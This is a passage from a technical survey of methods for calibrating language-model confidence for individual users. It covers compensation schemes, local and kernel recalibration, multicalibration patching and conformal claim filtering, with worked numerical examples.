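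Zhao and Ermon used 2015 flight records to simulate an airline that offered delay insurance. When μ + c was 20%, a passenger who wanted to receive $100 if the flight was delayed would pay $25 if it was on time. Some simulated passengers ignored delays, some trusted the airline's forecast, and some assumed the worst and always bought insurance. The insurance increased both the airline's revenue and the combined benefit to airline and passengers, because cautious passengers became willing to pay more for tickets. This result depends on how the passengers were assumed to behave.

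In further simulations with 20 decision tasks, the forecaster's average loss approached zero within a reasonable number of bets, and the margins were usually small. Several simpler algorithms often failed to break even. On a dataset with known true probabilities, the forecast of a person's expected loss was almost always wrong, even after recalibration. Once the payments were included, the expected loss always stayed within the forecast range.

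### What a language model provider would pay for

Unlike randomisation, compensation works for yes/no outcomes, so a provider could offer it based on whether an answer is correct. Suppose a model gives an answer with 90% confidence, and a user who acts on it gains $50 if it is right and loses $150 if it is wrong. The expected gain is $30, and the stake, which is the difference between the two outcomes, is $200. If the provider adds no margin, the user pays $20 if the answer is right and receives $180 if it is wrong, ending up with $30 either way. If the model is right only 70% of the time for this user, the provider loses an average of $40 per answer, which is the stake multiplied by the 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

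The provider's total cost therefore depends on how stakes correlate with gaps. If the model is calibrated on average and stakes depend only on the stated confidence, overconfidence for some users cancels underconfidence for others, and the provider breaks even. Zhao and Ermon prove that average calibration is equivalent to breaking even against every such betting strategy. If strategies can also depend on which of several groups a query belongs to, breaking even requires multicalibration. Breaking even against every strategy based on the full query would require individual calibration.

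Overconfidence becomes expensive when it coincides with high stakes, for example if a model is too confident about tax disputes and too cautious about trivia. Clustered errors also make payments less predictable. For a user who sends fifty queries with these stakes, the standard deviation of the provider's net payment is about $420 if the model's errors are independent and about $1,390 if the within-user correlation is 0.2. A provider with many users can absorb this variation, but an error that affects thousands of them at once, such as a misreading of a new law, is harder to absorb.

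Someone also has to determine whether each answer was right, and the user has a financial reason to say that it wasn't. Some harms, such as an injury from a wrong drug dose, are hard to compensate with money. Users could also profit by asking questions they know the model gets wrong, which would raise the margin for honest users too.

Related proposals use simpler forms of insurance. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) describes a forecaster who offers odds on events such as frost, and a plant grower who bets against the forecaster to offset losses. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) proposes liability insurance for AI legal advice, which would compensate users harmed by errors and spread the cost over all users. Premiums that depend on performance would give providers a reason to improve their systems. Such insurance could cover harm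 from wrong answers without using the stated confidence as the price of a bet.

Without payments, guarantees about decisions hold only on average. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduces decision calibration, which lets users correctly compute a decision rule's average loss over the whole population. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) shows that decision calibration is equivalent to average calibration for yes/no outcomes and simple losses that depend on the type of mistake. *U-Calibration* (2023) proves that people who act on a long sequence of forecasts have regret of at most four times the total calibration error over that sequence. If the sequence combines many users' queries, one user can still have large losses when the total error is small.

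## Calibration among similar queries: local and kernel methods

Compensation protects a user's money but leaves the model's probability wrong. Results on similar past queries can help correct it. If a model gave 67% confidence on a hundred earlier questions about capital gains tax and got only half of them right, its confidence on the next such question should be closer to 50%. Local calibration uses such results to measure and correct errors in the model's confidence. How much this helps a user depends on whether the model is equally accurate on the queries treated as similar.

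### The local calibration error

Luo and colleagues define the local calibration error (LCE) at a query x from a set of graded queries xᵢ with outcomes yᵢ (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

LCE(x) = | Σ k(x, xᵢ) · (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ) | / Σ k(x, xᵢ).

Both sums include only the graded queries whose confidence falls in the same bin as h(x). Luo and colleagues use 15 equal-width bins. The bins prevent overconfidence at 90% from cancelling underconfidence at 60%.

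The term h(xᵢ) − yᵢ is the gap between confidence and outcome for one graded query. The kernel k(x, xᵢ) weights this gap by the query's similarity to x, and dividing by the total weight gives a weighted average. To measure similarity, Luo and colleagues use a neural network to convert each input into a list of d numbers, φ(x), called an embedding. Their kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / (dγ)),

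where the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 with distance. The bandwidth γ controls how quickly it falls.

When γ is very large, all similarities are close to 1, and the LCE is the ordinary gap between average confidence and accuracy in the bin. When γ is very small, only x and exact copies of it have any weight. With many independent results for x, the LCE would then approach the individual calibration error, |h(x) − q(x)|. With only one result y, as is usual, it is |h(x) − y|, so a confidence of 70% has an LCE of 0.3 or 0.7 however well calibrated it is. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the highest LCE of any image reached 1 at small bandwidths.

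A useful bandwidth lies between these extremes. Luo and colleagues prove that estimating the LCE everywhere to within ε takes at most about d/(α⁴ε²) graded examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here α is a lower bound on the average kernel weight around any input, counting examples outside that input's confidence bin as zero. The most isolated input therefore determines the bound on the number of examples, and halving α makes that bound 16 times larger.

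In the ImageNet confidence bin with the best average calibration, the overall gap was 0.0061 but the average LCE was 0.0411. Luo and colleagues conclude that overconfident and underconfident predictions formed separate clusters. Chance could explain some of the difference. The LCE is an absolute value, so random variation in small neighbourhoods inflates it, just as small samples inflate the ECE. If accuracy in the bin was between 50% and 70%, neighbourhoods equivalent to about 80 to 95 images would produce an average LCE this high by chance alone.

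### Recalibration with six graded queries

The matching correction, local recalibration (LoRe), replaces the model's confidence with the weighted accuracy of similar queries in the same bin:

h′(x) = Σ k(x, xᵢ) · yᵢ / Σ k(x, xᵢ).

Suppose a model gives 67% confidence in an answer about capital gains tax on a flat, and six graded queries have the same confidence.

| Graded query | Similarity to the new query | Model's answer |
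|---|---|---|
| Capital gains tax on a house | 0.9 | Wrong |
| Capital gains tax on shares | 0.8 | Right |
| Inheritance tax on a house | 0.6 | Wrong |
| Tax on rental income | 0.4 | Right |
| Return of a tenant's deposit | 0.2 | Right |
| Baking bread | 0.1 | Right |

Four of the six answers are right, so the model is calibrated on average. The correction takes three steps.

1. Add up all the similarities, which gives 3.0.
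2. Add up the similarities of the queries with right answers, which gives 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.5.
3. Divide the second sum by the first, which gives a new confidence of 50%.

The LCE at the new query is the difference between 67% and 50%, or about 17 points.

Six queries are far too few in practice. The effective number of queries is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, here 9/2.02, or about 4.5. The standard error of the new confidence is therefore about 24 points, which is larger than the correction. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would require an effective number of about 100 queries.

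The result also depends on the bandwidth. With this kernel, halving γ squares every similarity, and doubling γ replaces each with its square root.

| Bandwidth | New confidence | Effective number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 67% | 6.0 |
| Doubled | 57% | 5.4 |
| As in the example | 50% | 4.5 |
| Halved | 42% | 3.3 |
| Very narrow | 0% | 1.0 |

A very wide kernel gives every query in the bin the bin's overall accuracy, while a very narrow one copies the outcome of the most similar query, which was wrong in this case.

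Luo and colleagues tested LoRe on crime records and photographs of faces. They grouped neighbourhoods by largest racial group, for example, and people by hair colour, then measured the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin of any group. LoRe wasn't given the groups, but on average it halved this gap compared with no recalibration. The gap was also 24% smaller than with the best method that used confidence alone. LoRe even did better than recalibrating each group separately, perhaps because it also uses evidence from similar cases outside a small group. The remaining errors were still large. In the test on neighbourhood crime rates, the largest gap fell from 0.59 to 0.35.

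### Kernels that compare only confidences

Some calibration measures use kernels without being local. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, introduce the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE). For m graded queries, its square is

MMCE² = (1/m²) · Σ (yᵢ − hᵢ)(yⱼ − hⱼ) · k(hᵢ, hⱼ),

where the sum covers all pairs i and j, and hᵢ is short for h(xᵢ). This kernel compares two confidences and ignores the queries. A tax question and a football question with 80% confidence count as identical.

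With unlimited data, the MMCE is zero exactly when the model is calibrated on average. It is therefore zero in the earlier four-question example, although the model is overconfident for one user and underconfident for the other. The kernel's advantage is that it replaces bins with a smooth measure that can be minimised while training a neural network. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) also applies kernels to predicted probabilities, so its choice of bandwidth concerns similarity in confidence, not in subject.

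In *Calibration by Distribution Matching*, Marx, Zalouk and Ermon (2023) put both types of kernel in one framework. They require real outcomes and outcomes drawn from the forecast to have the same distribution given some variable Z. If Z is the forecast itself, the condition for yes/no outcomes is average calibration. The condition is group calibration if Z is a group label, local calibration if Z is an embedding φ(X), and individual calibration if Z is the full input X.

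Their measure can be part of the training loss for any of these choices. On ten tabular data tasks, training with it gave better calibration and sharpness than recalibration alone. But choosing Z = X doesn't avoid the impossibility theorems. For yes/no outcomes, the measure averages the product of two queries' errors, y − h, weighted by the queries' similarity. If the errors follow no pattern, these products average to zero, so a low value can't confirm individual calibration. Marx and colleagues also note that minimising the measure in training doesn't guarantee calibration on new data.

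### Learned similarities

LoRe uses a fixed embedding from a network trained for another purpose. *Taking a Step Back with KCal* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2022) instead trains the similarity for the task. KCal is for classifiers, which choose one of several labels. It takes the embedding that a trained classifier computes just before its final layer and learns to compress it, usually to 32 numbers. The new probability of each label is the share of kernel weight that belongs to calibration examples with that label. KCal doesn't use the classifier's original confidence, so it can change the answer as well as the probability.

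Lin and colleagues prove that KCal's probabilities approach the true probabilities given the compressed embedding, if the data are smooth enough. This is weaker than individual calibration because inputs with the same compressed embedding get the same probabilities even if their true chances differ. Across image and health datasets, KCal had the best average rank of ten methods on accuracy, the Brier score and calibration of each label's probability. Several other methods did slightly better on the ordinary ECE.

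Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, extend local calibration from the probability of a classifier's top answer to all the probabilities it gives. They call a classifier locally calibrated if, for each input, its probabilities differ in total by at most a small amount from the kernel-weighted label frequencies around that input. They prove that, as the data grow, local calibration also limits the classifier's average calibration error. A language model's confidence that its answer is right involves only two outcomes, so the extension matters mainly when a model gives a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question.

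LoCal Nets trains a small network that produces new features and new probabilities from an existing classifier's features. The training loss has two terms. The first uses the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how far the new probabilities are from the local label frequencies. The second rewards features for which an input's neighbours tend to share its label. The network uses the neighbours only during training, so afterwards it is as fast as an ordinary classifier.

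On three image datasets, LoCal Nets had the lowest average LCE of the methods tested, though the margin over variants of KCal was sometimes small. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the averages were 0.0079 for LoCal Nets and 0.0086 for a KCal variant. On the other two datasets, the highest LCE of any image with LoCal Nets was still about 0.7, and a variant of KCal did better on this measure on one of them, a set of microscope images of tissue. Barbera and colleagues say the bandwidth needs careful tuning, because small values leave too little data and large ones hide local differences. They also cite evidence that models tend to be worse calibrated on inputs with few neighbours, which is a concern for anyone with unusual queries.

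### What smoothness buys

A Lipschitz condition makes precise the assumption that similar queries have similar chances of a right answer. It requires a constant L such that

|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of queries, where x and x′ now stand for their positions in the embedding space.

If L is known, neighbours can be used to bound q(x) for a single query. Suppose L is 0.5 and 400 graded queries lie within a distance of 0.1 from x. The model's chance of answering each one correctly differs from q(x) by at most 5 percentage points. If it answered 70% of them correctly, the standard error is at most 2.3 points, so q(x) is within about 10 points of 70% with roughly 95% confidence. But the bound depends on the assumed L, which the data can't confirm.

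If n graded queries are spread evenly over a d-dimensional space, q(x) can be estimated by the accuracy on all queries within a distance r of x. The error that remains follows from a trade-off in the choice of r.

1. The neighbours' chances differ from q(x) by at most L · r.
2. The number of neighbours is proportional to n · rᵈ, so the error due to chance is proportional to 1/√(n · rᵈ).
3. A larger r increases the first error and reduces the second. For a fixed L, they balance when r is proportional to n^(−1/(d+2)), and the total error is then proportional to n^(−1/(d+2)) too.

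Liu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for forecasts of numerical outcomes. Their method trains a prediction model on half of the data and records its errors on the other half. To estimate, for example, the 90th percentile of the outcome for a new input, it takes the 90th percentile of the errors at nearby inputs and adds it to the prediction. The proof makes three assumptions about the errors.

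- The percentile is Lipschitz, so it changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs.
- The percentile stays within fixed limits.
- The errors have a probability density that is above some positive minimum near the percentile.

The mean squared error of the estimated percentile is then at most proportional to L^(2d/(d+2)) · n^(−2/(d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Its square root shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(d+2)) derived above. Liu and colleagues also show that no method can achieve a faster rate for all distributions of this kind. Without the Lipschitz assumption, convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

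The bound is an average over inputs, so it limits how many inputs can have large errors but doesn't guarantee a small error for any particular one. The third assumption also excludes right-or-wrong outcomes, because they have no density. But the proof that no method can achieve a faster rate comes from the theory of estimating averages, where the same rate applies, and the chance of being right is the average of a yes/no outcome.

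### The cost of dimension

The rate worsens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. The table ignores constants, so it shows orders of magnitude only.

| Dimensions d | n^(−1/(d+2)) at n = 1 million | Graded queries needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 10 million |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1 trillion |
| 20 | 0.53 | 10²² |

A probability estimate with an error of 0.53 is useless, because always answering 50% would never be off by more than 0.5. In 20 dimensions, even a million queries leave most points with no close neighbours, and text embeddings typically have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

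These rates describe the worst case, and real data can be much easier. Liu and colleagues prove that d₀ replaces d in the rate if the errors depend on the input only through a d₀-dimensional summary. They also recommend starting from a good prediction model, because its errors usually vary less between inputs than the outcomes do, which reduces L. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the equivalent is to estimate the gap between confidence and accuracy instead of accuracy itself.

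Liu and colleagues tested their method on three sets of US medical spending data, after reducing the number of dimensions in the input. On two of the sets, the method's average error in percentile levels was between 0.005 and 0.024, compared with about 0.05 for the best alternative. On the third, an existing method did equally well. But these figures measure average calibration, not whether the percentiles were right for individual patients. If the reduced input omits something relevant, the method can at best be calibrated for groups of people who look the same in the reduced data.

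### Results with language models

Text embeddings usually place queries with similar meanings close together, but similar meaning doesn't imply similar difficulty. A model without tools may easily answer "What is 12 × 13?" and fail on "What is 48,271 × 90,356?". Similarly, the winner of the 2018 football World Cup is much better known than the winner of a regional league in 1958. Where such pairs are neighbours, L is very large. The confidence bins in the LCE help when the model is less confident about the harder query, because the two queries then fall in different bins, but not when it is equally confident about both.

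Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, therefore learn an embedding in which queries with similar calibration errors are close together. They estimate the gap q(x) − h(x) as the kernel-weighted average of y − h among graded queries. If an embedding mixes overconfident and underconfident answers in one neighbourhood, the errors cancel and the estimate is near zero, so they train the embedding to make the squared estimates large. This alone could isolate every query and treat its single random outcome as a real gap, so they add a penalty for neighbourhoods with too little weight. They choose the bandwidth and the penalty that give the lowest Brier score on separate data after correction.

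In a simulation with 10,000 points in three clusters, the model looked almost calibrated overall, but it was overconfident in one cluster and underconfident in another. The estimated calibration gaps had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. The estimates were less accurate when the gaps were small and changed sign over short distances. The simulated inputs had only two dimensions, so this was a much easier problem than text.

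Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested twelve language models on four benchmarks. Calibration often varied between types of query, with distinct regions of overconfidence and underconfidence, but some models had roughly the same bias throughout a benchmark. Local correction reduced calibration error in the badly calibrated regions, where corrections based on confidence alone were less effective. It helped most where calibration varied most. But their estimate doesn't separate queries by confidence, so opposite errors at high and low confidence in the same neighbourhood can still cancel out.

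A fixed embedding gave more modest results. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) looked up the 20 most similar graded queries for each new one. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the answer was right from the neighbours' outcomes and similarities and the model's stated confidence. Across three models from the GPT-4.1 family and four question sets, the classifier had a lower ECE than temperature scaling, which ignores the query, in five of the twelve cases and a higher ECE in seven.

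The neighbours did slightly improve the ranking of answers, raising the AUROC in eleven of the twelve cases, by about 0.015 on average. Mbacke and colleagues got larger gains by adding measures of how much 20 extra replies to the same question varied. Adding the queries' full embeddings to the classifier gave no consistent improvement, which they attribute to the embeddings' many dimensions. They also note that the method needs a large set of graded queries to find good neighbours. Since ECE is an average, these tests don't show whether calibration improved within neighbourhoods.

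*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) uses neighbours without a kernel. It puts the five most similar past questions into a model's prompt, with their answers and whether each answer was right, and has the model give a confidence. The model can assess how relevant each example is, but the search for similar questions still depends on an embedding.

### When a user's queries share a neighbourhood

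For one user, the gap between accuracy and confidence has two parts:

user's accuracy − confidence = (neighbourhood's accuracy − confidence) + (user's accuracy − neighbourhood's accuracy).

Local calibration makes the first part small, but the second part is small only if the user's queries are typical of the neighbourhoods they fall in.

A programmer's fifty ordinary questions about one software library probably fall in one neighbourhood. If the model is overconfident about that library with every user, local recalibration will correct most of the error. Another user's questions about cooking, tax and football fall in several neighbourhoods, but this isn't a problem in itself, because the correction works separately in each.

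Locally calibrated confidence can still be wrong for some users if they differ in ways the embedding doesn't capture. For example, if the embedding places beginners' questions about a software library close to those of its developers, and the model does worse on the developers' questions, its confidence can be right on average across both groups but too high for the developers. Confidence can also be too high after a misunderstanding early in a conversation if the embedding covers only the latest query, which may look just like other people's.

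Local recalibration therefore removes only the part of the within-user correlation that comes from where a user's queries lie in the embedding space. In the earlier example with 90% confidence and a correlation of 0.2, users' accuracies had a standard deviation of 13.4 points. If location explained three quarters of the variance between users, local recalibration would reduce that standard deviation to about 6.7 points.

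The neighbourhood must also contain enough graded queries. Measuring an accuracy of 70% with a standard error of 5 points takes about 84 of them. If only one query in 10,000 concerns the user's library, a random sample would need about 840,000 graded queries to include 84 about that library. It would need more if the method also separates queries by confidence. With a smaller sample, the kernel must either rely on a few outcomes or widen to include other libraries.

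Lin and colleagues' results for KCal on health data suggest how much individual differences can matter, if we treat the patients as users. On brain recordings, KCal reduced the average calibration error across labels from 0.080 to 0.020 when calibration and test recordings could come from the same patients. When they came from different patients, the error fell only from 0.081 to 0.047. On sleep recordings, it fell from 0.045 to 0.019 when patients could overlap and to 0.038 when they could not, although the test without overlap had only six patients for calibration. Lin and colleagues suggest that the embeddings transfer well between patients, but that the right way to turn them into predictions varies by patient.

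## Calibration for many overlapping groups of queries

Local methods group queries by distance in an embedding, which can miss differences that matter to a user. Multicalibration instead requires the model's confidence to be calibrated within every group on a given list. A group can be any set of queries that a program can recognise, such as questions about tax, questions in Portuguese or questions whose answer contains a number, and one query can belong to several groups.

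*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced this condition to stop prediction algorithms from neglecting parts of the population. Suppose most members of a poor community are unlikely to repay a loan, and a bank's model gives every member the community's average chance of repaying. The model is calibrated for the community, but the bank turns away members who would have repaid. Requiring calibration for the creditworthy members as a separate group would force the model to give them a higher chance of repaying, if their data distinguishes them from the others.

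The list can't include every possible group, because some can be picked out only once the outcomes are known. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only groups that a computation of limited complexity can recognise from the input. They also require each group to make up at least a set share of the population.

### The patching algorithm

Recalibrating each group separately doesn't work when groups overlap, because a tax question in Portuguese would get one confidence from the tax group and another from the Portuguese group. The algorithm instead makes one correction at a time. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with four steps.

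1. For each group and each confidence level, measure the gap between accuracy and confidence on graded queries.
2. Find the combination of group and confidence level with the largest value of share × gap², where the share is its fraction of all queries.
3. Replace the confidence on those queries with their observed accuracy. This correction is called a patch.
4. Repeat until, in every group, the average squared gap multiplied by the group's share is at most a tolerance α.

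Suppose queries come in three equally common kinds, the model gives 60% confidence on every query, and the list contains two groups, tax and Portuguese.

| Query | True chance | Start | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, in English | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Tax, in Portuguese | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Cooking, in Portuguese | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

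The model starts out calibrated on average and for Portuguese, where accuracies of 40% and 80% average to 60%. It is overconfident on tax, where accuracy is 50%, so the first patch lowers its confidence on both kinds of tax question to 50%. The two kinds of Portuguese question now have different confidences, and their errors no longer cancel. The second patch raises confidence on cooking to 80%, and the third lowers confidence on Portuguese tax questions to 40%. The only tax questions still at 50% are the English ones, which the fourth patch returns to 60%.

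The first patch made the confidence on English tax questions worse but improved the overall Brier score. Each patch lowers the Brier score on the graded queries by exactly share × gap², which is 0.0067 for the first patch and 0.0133 for the second. The score can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must stop. With confidences rounded to a grid, Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² patches, where α is the tolerance. The final confidences also depend on α. With α = 0.005, the algorithm would stop after the second patch and leave both kinds of tax question at 50%.

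Adding a group can make the final confidences worse. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* gives an example with three equally common inputs whose true chances are 100%, 0% and 60%, and whose initial confidences are 20%, 80% and 20%. If the first two inputs form the only group, the algorithm corrects them to 100% and 0%, and the Brier score falls from 0.56 to 0.13. If a group of all three inputs is added, the largest patch raises both inputs at 20% to their average accuracy of 80%. All three inputs then have the same confidence, and the algorithm stops at a Brier score of 0.32 because the example uses a loose tolerance. Even with a tolerance of zero, it could never separate the first two inputs again, because they would always have the same groups and the same confidence.

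### How rich a family of groups can be

Multicalibration needs enough data to check every group. Besides arbitrary subgroups, Barber and colleagues studied limited families of groups. Their results concern the coverage of prediction sets, not confidence, and depend on the family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of queries such that, for every subset, some group in the family contains the queries in that subset and none of the others in the set. For example, the family of all spheres in a d-dimensional space has a VC dimension of d + 1.

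Barber and colleagues require a chosen level of coverage, such as 90%, in every group in the family that makes up at least a share s of all queries. For each group that contains the new query, their method computes a threshold from past queries in that group. It then applies the largest of these thresholds. This works for coverage because enlarging a set can't remove the true answer from it. It wouldn't work for confidence, which can be too high or too low.

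With n past queries, they prove two results.

- If the family can pick out every subset of almost any 2n + 2 queries, no method can do better than raising overall coverage until it protects all subgroups of share s. The proof covers a slightly stronger guarantee, which must hold for all exchangeable data.
- If the VC dimension is well below s · n / log²(n), their method's intervals are nearly as short as those of a similar method that knows the true distribution.

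The second condition gives a rough idea of how much data different families need. The table shows the n at which s · n / log²(n) equals the VC dimension. The real requirement differs by a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify.

| Family of groups | VC dimension | Smallest share | Past queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of one million groups | At most 19 | 1% | 300,000 |
| All spheres in a 768-dimensional embedding | 769 | 1% | 22 million |
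| One group for each of a million users, plus all queries | 2 | One in a million | 850 million |

The first row holds because picking out every subset of m queries takes 2ᵐ groups, so a list of K groups has a VC dimension of at most log₂(K). A long list therefore needs a manageable amount of data if its groups are large. A family with one group per user has a very low VC dimension because users' queries don't overlap, but each user's share of the queries is so small that this family needs the most data of the three.

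### When a listed group protects a user

Few users ask exactly the queries that make up a group, but multicalibration can protect other users too. To see which ones, treat a user's queries as a reweighting of everybody's queries. Let

w(x) = (share of the user's queries that are x) / (share of all queries that are x).

A user who asks x twice as often as people in general has w(x) = 2. If the model is as likely to be right for this user as for anyone else who asks x, any average over the user's queries is an average over all queries weighted by w. The model is then calibrated for the user if

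E[w(X) · (Y − p) · 1{h(X) = p}] = 0, for every p,

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Now suppose the weights are a combination of the listed groups, so that there are constants c_S for which

w(x) = Σ c_S · 1{x in S}.

Substituting this into the previous formula splits the expectation into one term per group:

Σ c_S · E[1{X in S} · (Y − p) · 1{h(X) = p}].

Exact multicalibration makes every term zero, so the user's calibration error is zero as well.

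For example, suppose 60% of a user's queries are legal questions and 40% are Portuguese ones. If the groups are only approximately calibrated, this user's ECE is at most 0.6 times the ECE for legal questions plus 0.4 times the ECE for Portuguese ones. This bound requires the user's queries to be typical of each group, as if drawn from it at random.

The constants can also be negative. In the example with three kinds of query, somebody who asks only English tax questions is covered if the list includes all queries as a group, because English tax questions are all queries minus the Portuguese ones. But subtraction magnifies errors. If English tax questions are only 1% of all queries, the bound on this user's ECE is about 199 times the ECE of the two larger groups, when these are equal. An ECE of 0.01 in each would give a bound of about 1.99, which guarantees nothing because ECE can't exceed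 1.

Calibration on every group doesn't guarantee calibration for a user whose queries are narrower than every group and whose weights aren't such a combination, because users' errors can cancel within a group just as they can over all queries. For example, the queries of somebody who asks about tax in Portuguese are narrower than both the tax group and the Portuguese group. The list could include the overlap of these two groups, but the number of overlaps grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten yes/no properties have 1,024 possible combinations, which contain less than 0.1% of queries each on average.

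The argument also fails if people who send the same text need different answers, because a group defined by the text can't separate them.

### Why each user can't be a group

A provider knows which account sent a query, so it could put every user on the list. Detommaso and colleagues explicitly allow groups based on information about the user, provided that it is available when the model answers. The difficulty is the size of the groups. Under their definition, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in a group can be as large as

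α / (the group's share of all queries).

The table uses α = 0.0001, which limits the root-mean-square gap over all queries (the square root of the average squared gap) to one percentage point.

| Group's share of queries | Allowed average squared gap | Allowed typical gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 |
| One in a million | 100 | No limit |

A squared gap can never exceed 1, so any group whose share is at most α meets the condition automatically. A company that sends 1% of all queries would get a weak guarantee, and a user who sends one query in a million would get none. Limiting that user's typical gap to 10 points would require α = 0.01 × 0.000001, or 10⁻⁸, which would raise the limit on the number of patches from 400 million to 4 × 10¹⁶.

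Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow the same error in every group, so small groups raise the cost in data instead. For a list of K groups with a smallest share of γ, the number of graded queries that their algorithm needs is at most proportional to

log(K) / (α^(11/2) · γ^(3/2)).

Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this bound, but reducing the smallest group's share from 1% to one in a million multiplies the bound by a million. Both definitions reflect the same shortage of graded answers, since a user with fifty queries can supply at most fifty. Grouping many similar users together would make each group larger.

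### Groups for language models

In the original applications, groups came from recorded attributes such as age or income. Prompts don't come with such attributes, so Detommaso and colleagues created groups by clustering the prompts' embeddings and by having the language model answer yes/no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. The questions produce groups that people can understand, but they make each answer slower and require more computation.

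They tested the methods with four small open models on six sets of questions. The basic patching algorithm overfitted because some patches relied on very few graded answers. On all six sets, its Brier score was worse than that of ordinary binning, which uses no groups. They then made three changes.

- Each patch covers all confidences above or below some value, instead of a single level, so it uses more data.
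- A patch rescales the confidences instead of shifting them all by the same amount.
- The algorithm stops when the Brier score on separate data stops improving, or when the next patch would cover too few queries.

The revised algorithm beat ordinary binning on five of the six sets, but lowered the average Brier score by at most about 0.005 more. On MMLU, the average score was 0.305 before calibration, 0.230 after binning and 0.225 after the revised algorithm, so ordinary binning alone gave most of the improvement.

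Results for sixteen broad MMLU topics were similar, although the algorithm used groups from the yes/no questions, not the topics. In law, the average squared gap fell from 0.126 to 0.0085, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 9 percentage points. Simple rescaling without groups reached 0.0096. The revised algorithm had a lower error than rescaling in all sixteen topics, and the difference was clear in a few, such as security (0.024 compared with 0.038).

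Manggala and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of two users with the same confidence, divide question-answer pairs into groups that don't overlap. A small language model, DistilBERT, turns each pair into an embedding of 768 numbers. A kd-tree then splits these embeddings into two groups along one dimension, splits each group along another, and so on to a chosen depth. Within each final group, the method sorts confidences into bins with about equal numbers of graded answers and replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin.

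Manggala and colleagues prove a bound on the error in every bin that holds for any distribution. Keeping the error within 10 points takes about 300 graded answers per bin when there are 1,000 in total, and about 500 when there are 20,000. The larger set is therefore enough for about 40 bins. With at least three bins in each part, the tree could have at most 13 parts, which is very few for the range of subjects people ask about.

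A second version therefore lets the parts share data. It first fits a curve relating confidence to accuracy in each part, and pulls the curves for parts with little data towards the overall one. With the Mistral model on MMLU, the average error within parts was 0.64 for the model's stated numerical confidence, 0.35 after ordinary binning, 0.26 after ordinary rescaling and 0.15 with this version. Manggala and colleagues report that calibration within parts improved by around 10–40% over all their tests. They acknowledge that some improvement was to be expected, because their methods aim to reduce this error. The improvement doesn't show how well the confidence would match accuracy on one person's narrower queries within a part.

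### Thresholds that depend on the query

Conformal methods can offer similar protection for long answers. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, split a model's response into claims, score each claim and delete those that score below a threshold. Earlier work chose one threshold for all prompts, which gave only a marginal guarantee, such as a 90% probability that no false claim remained.

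Their method calculates a different threshold for each prompt from a list of features, such as its topic. It uses quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average. The resulting guarantee has the same form as the condition for a reweighted user:

E[f(X) · (1{the filtered response is acceptable} − (1 − α))] = 0,

for every function f that is a weighted sum of the features. Here α is the allowed failure rate. If the features are group labels, the guarantee holds within each group. It also holds for any user whose weights w(x) are a weighted sum of the features.

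In one test, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and a response was acceptable if at most three false claims remained after filtering. With a single threshold, the failure rate varied with how often people viewed the person's page. The new method held the rate close to the target at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. A user interested in minor historical figures would therefore get reliable but much shorter answers.

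Strict targets can remove almost everything, as when a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly every claim from an answer about the shingles vaccine. Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed probability vary, choosing it so that about 70% of the claims remain. For the vaccine answer, the probability was 63%, and nearly all of the text remained. On medical questions, the guaranteed probabilities were mostly between 50% and 85%, and they matched the actual frequencies. The guaranteed probability works like a confidence for the whole response, and the method can calibrate it within chosen groups. Unlike multicalibration, the guarantee averages over the graded data used for calibration as well as over new queries. It also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as past ones, which fails if people's use changes over time.

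*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the same idea to repeated sampling. A model generates many candidate answers, a second program scores them, and the method returns those that pass a threshold that depends on the prompt. The method aims to return a set that contains at least one correct answer. It guarantees that coverage, the probability that the set does so, is at least 1 − α under any nonnegative reweighting of the prompts that is a weighted sum of the features.

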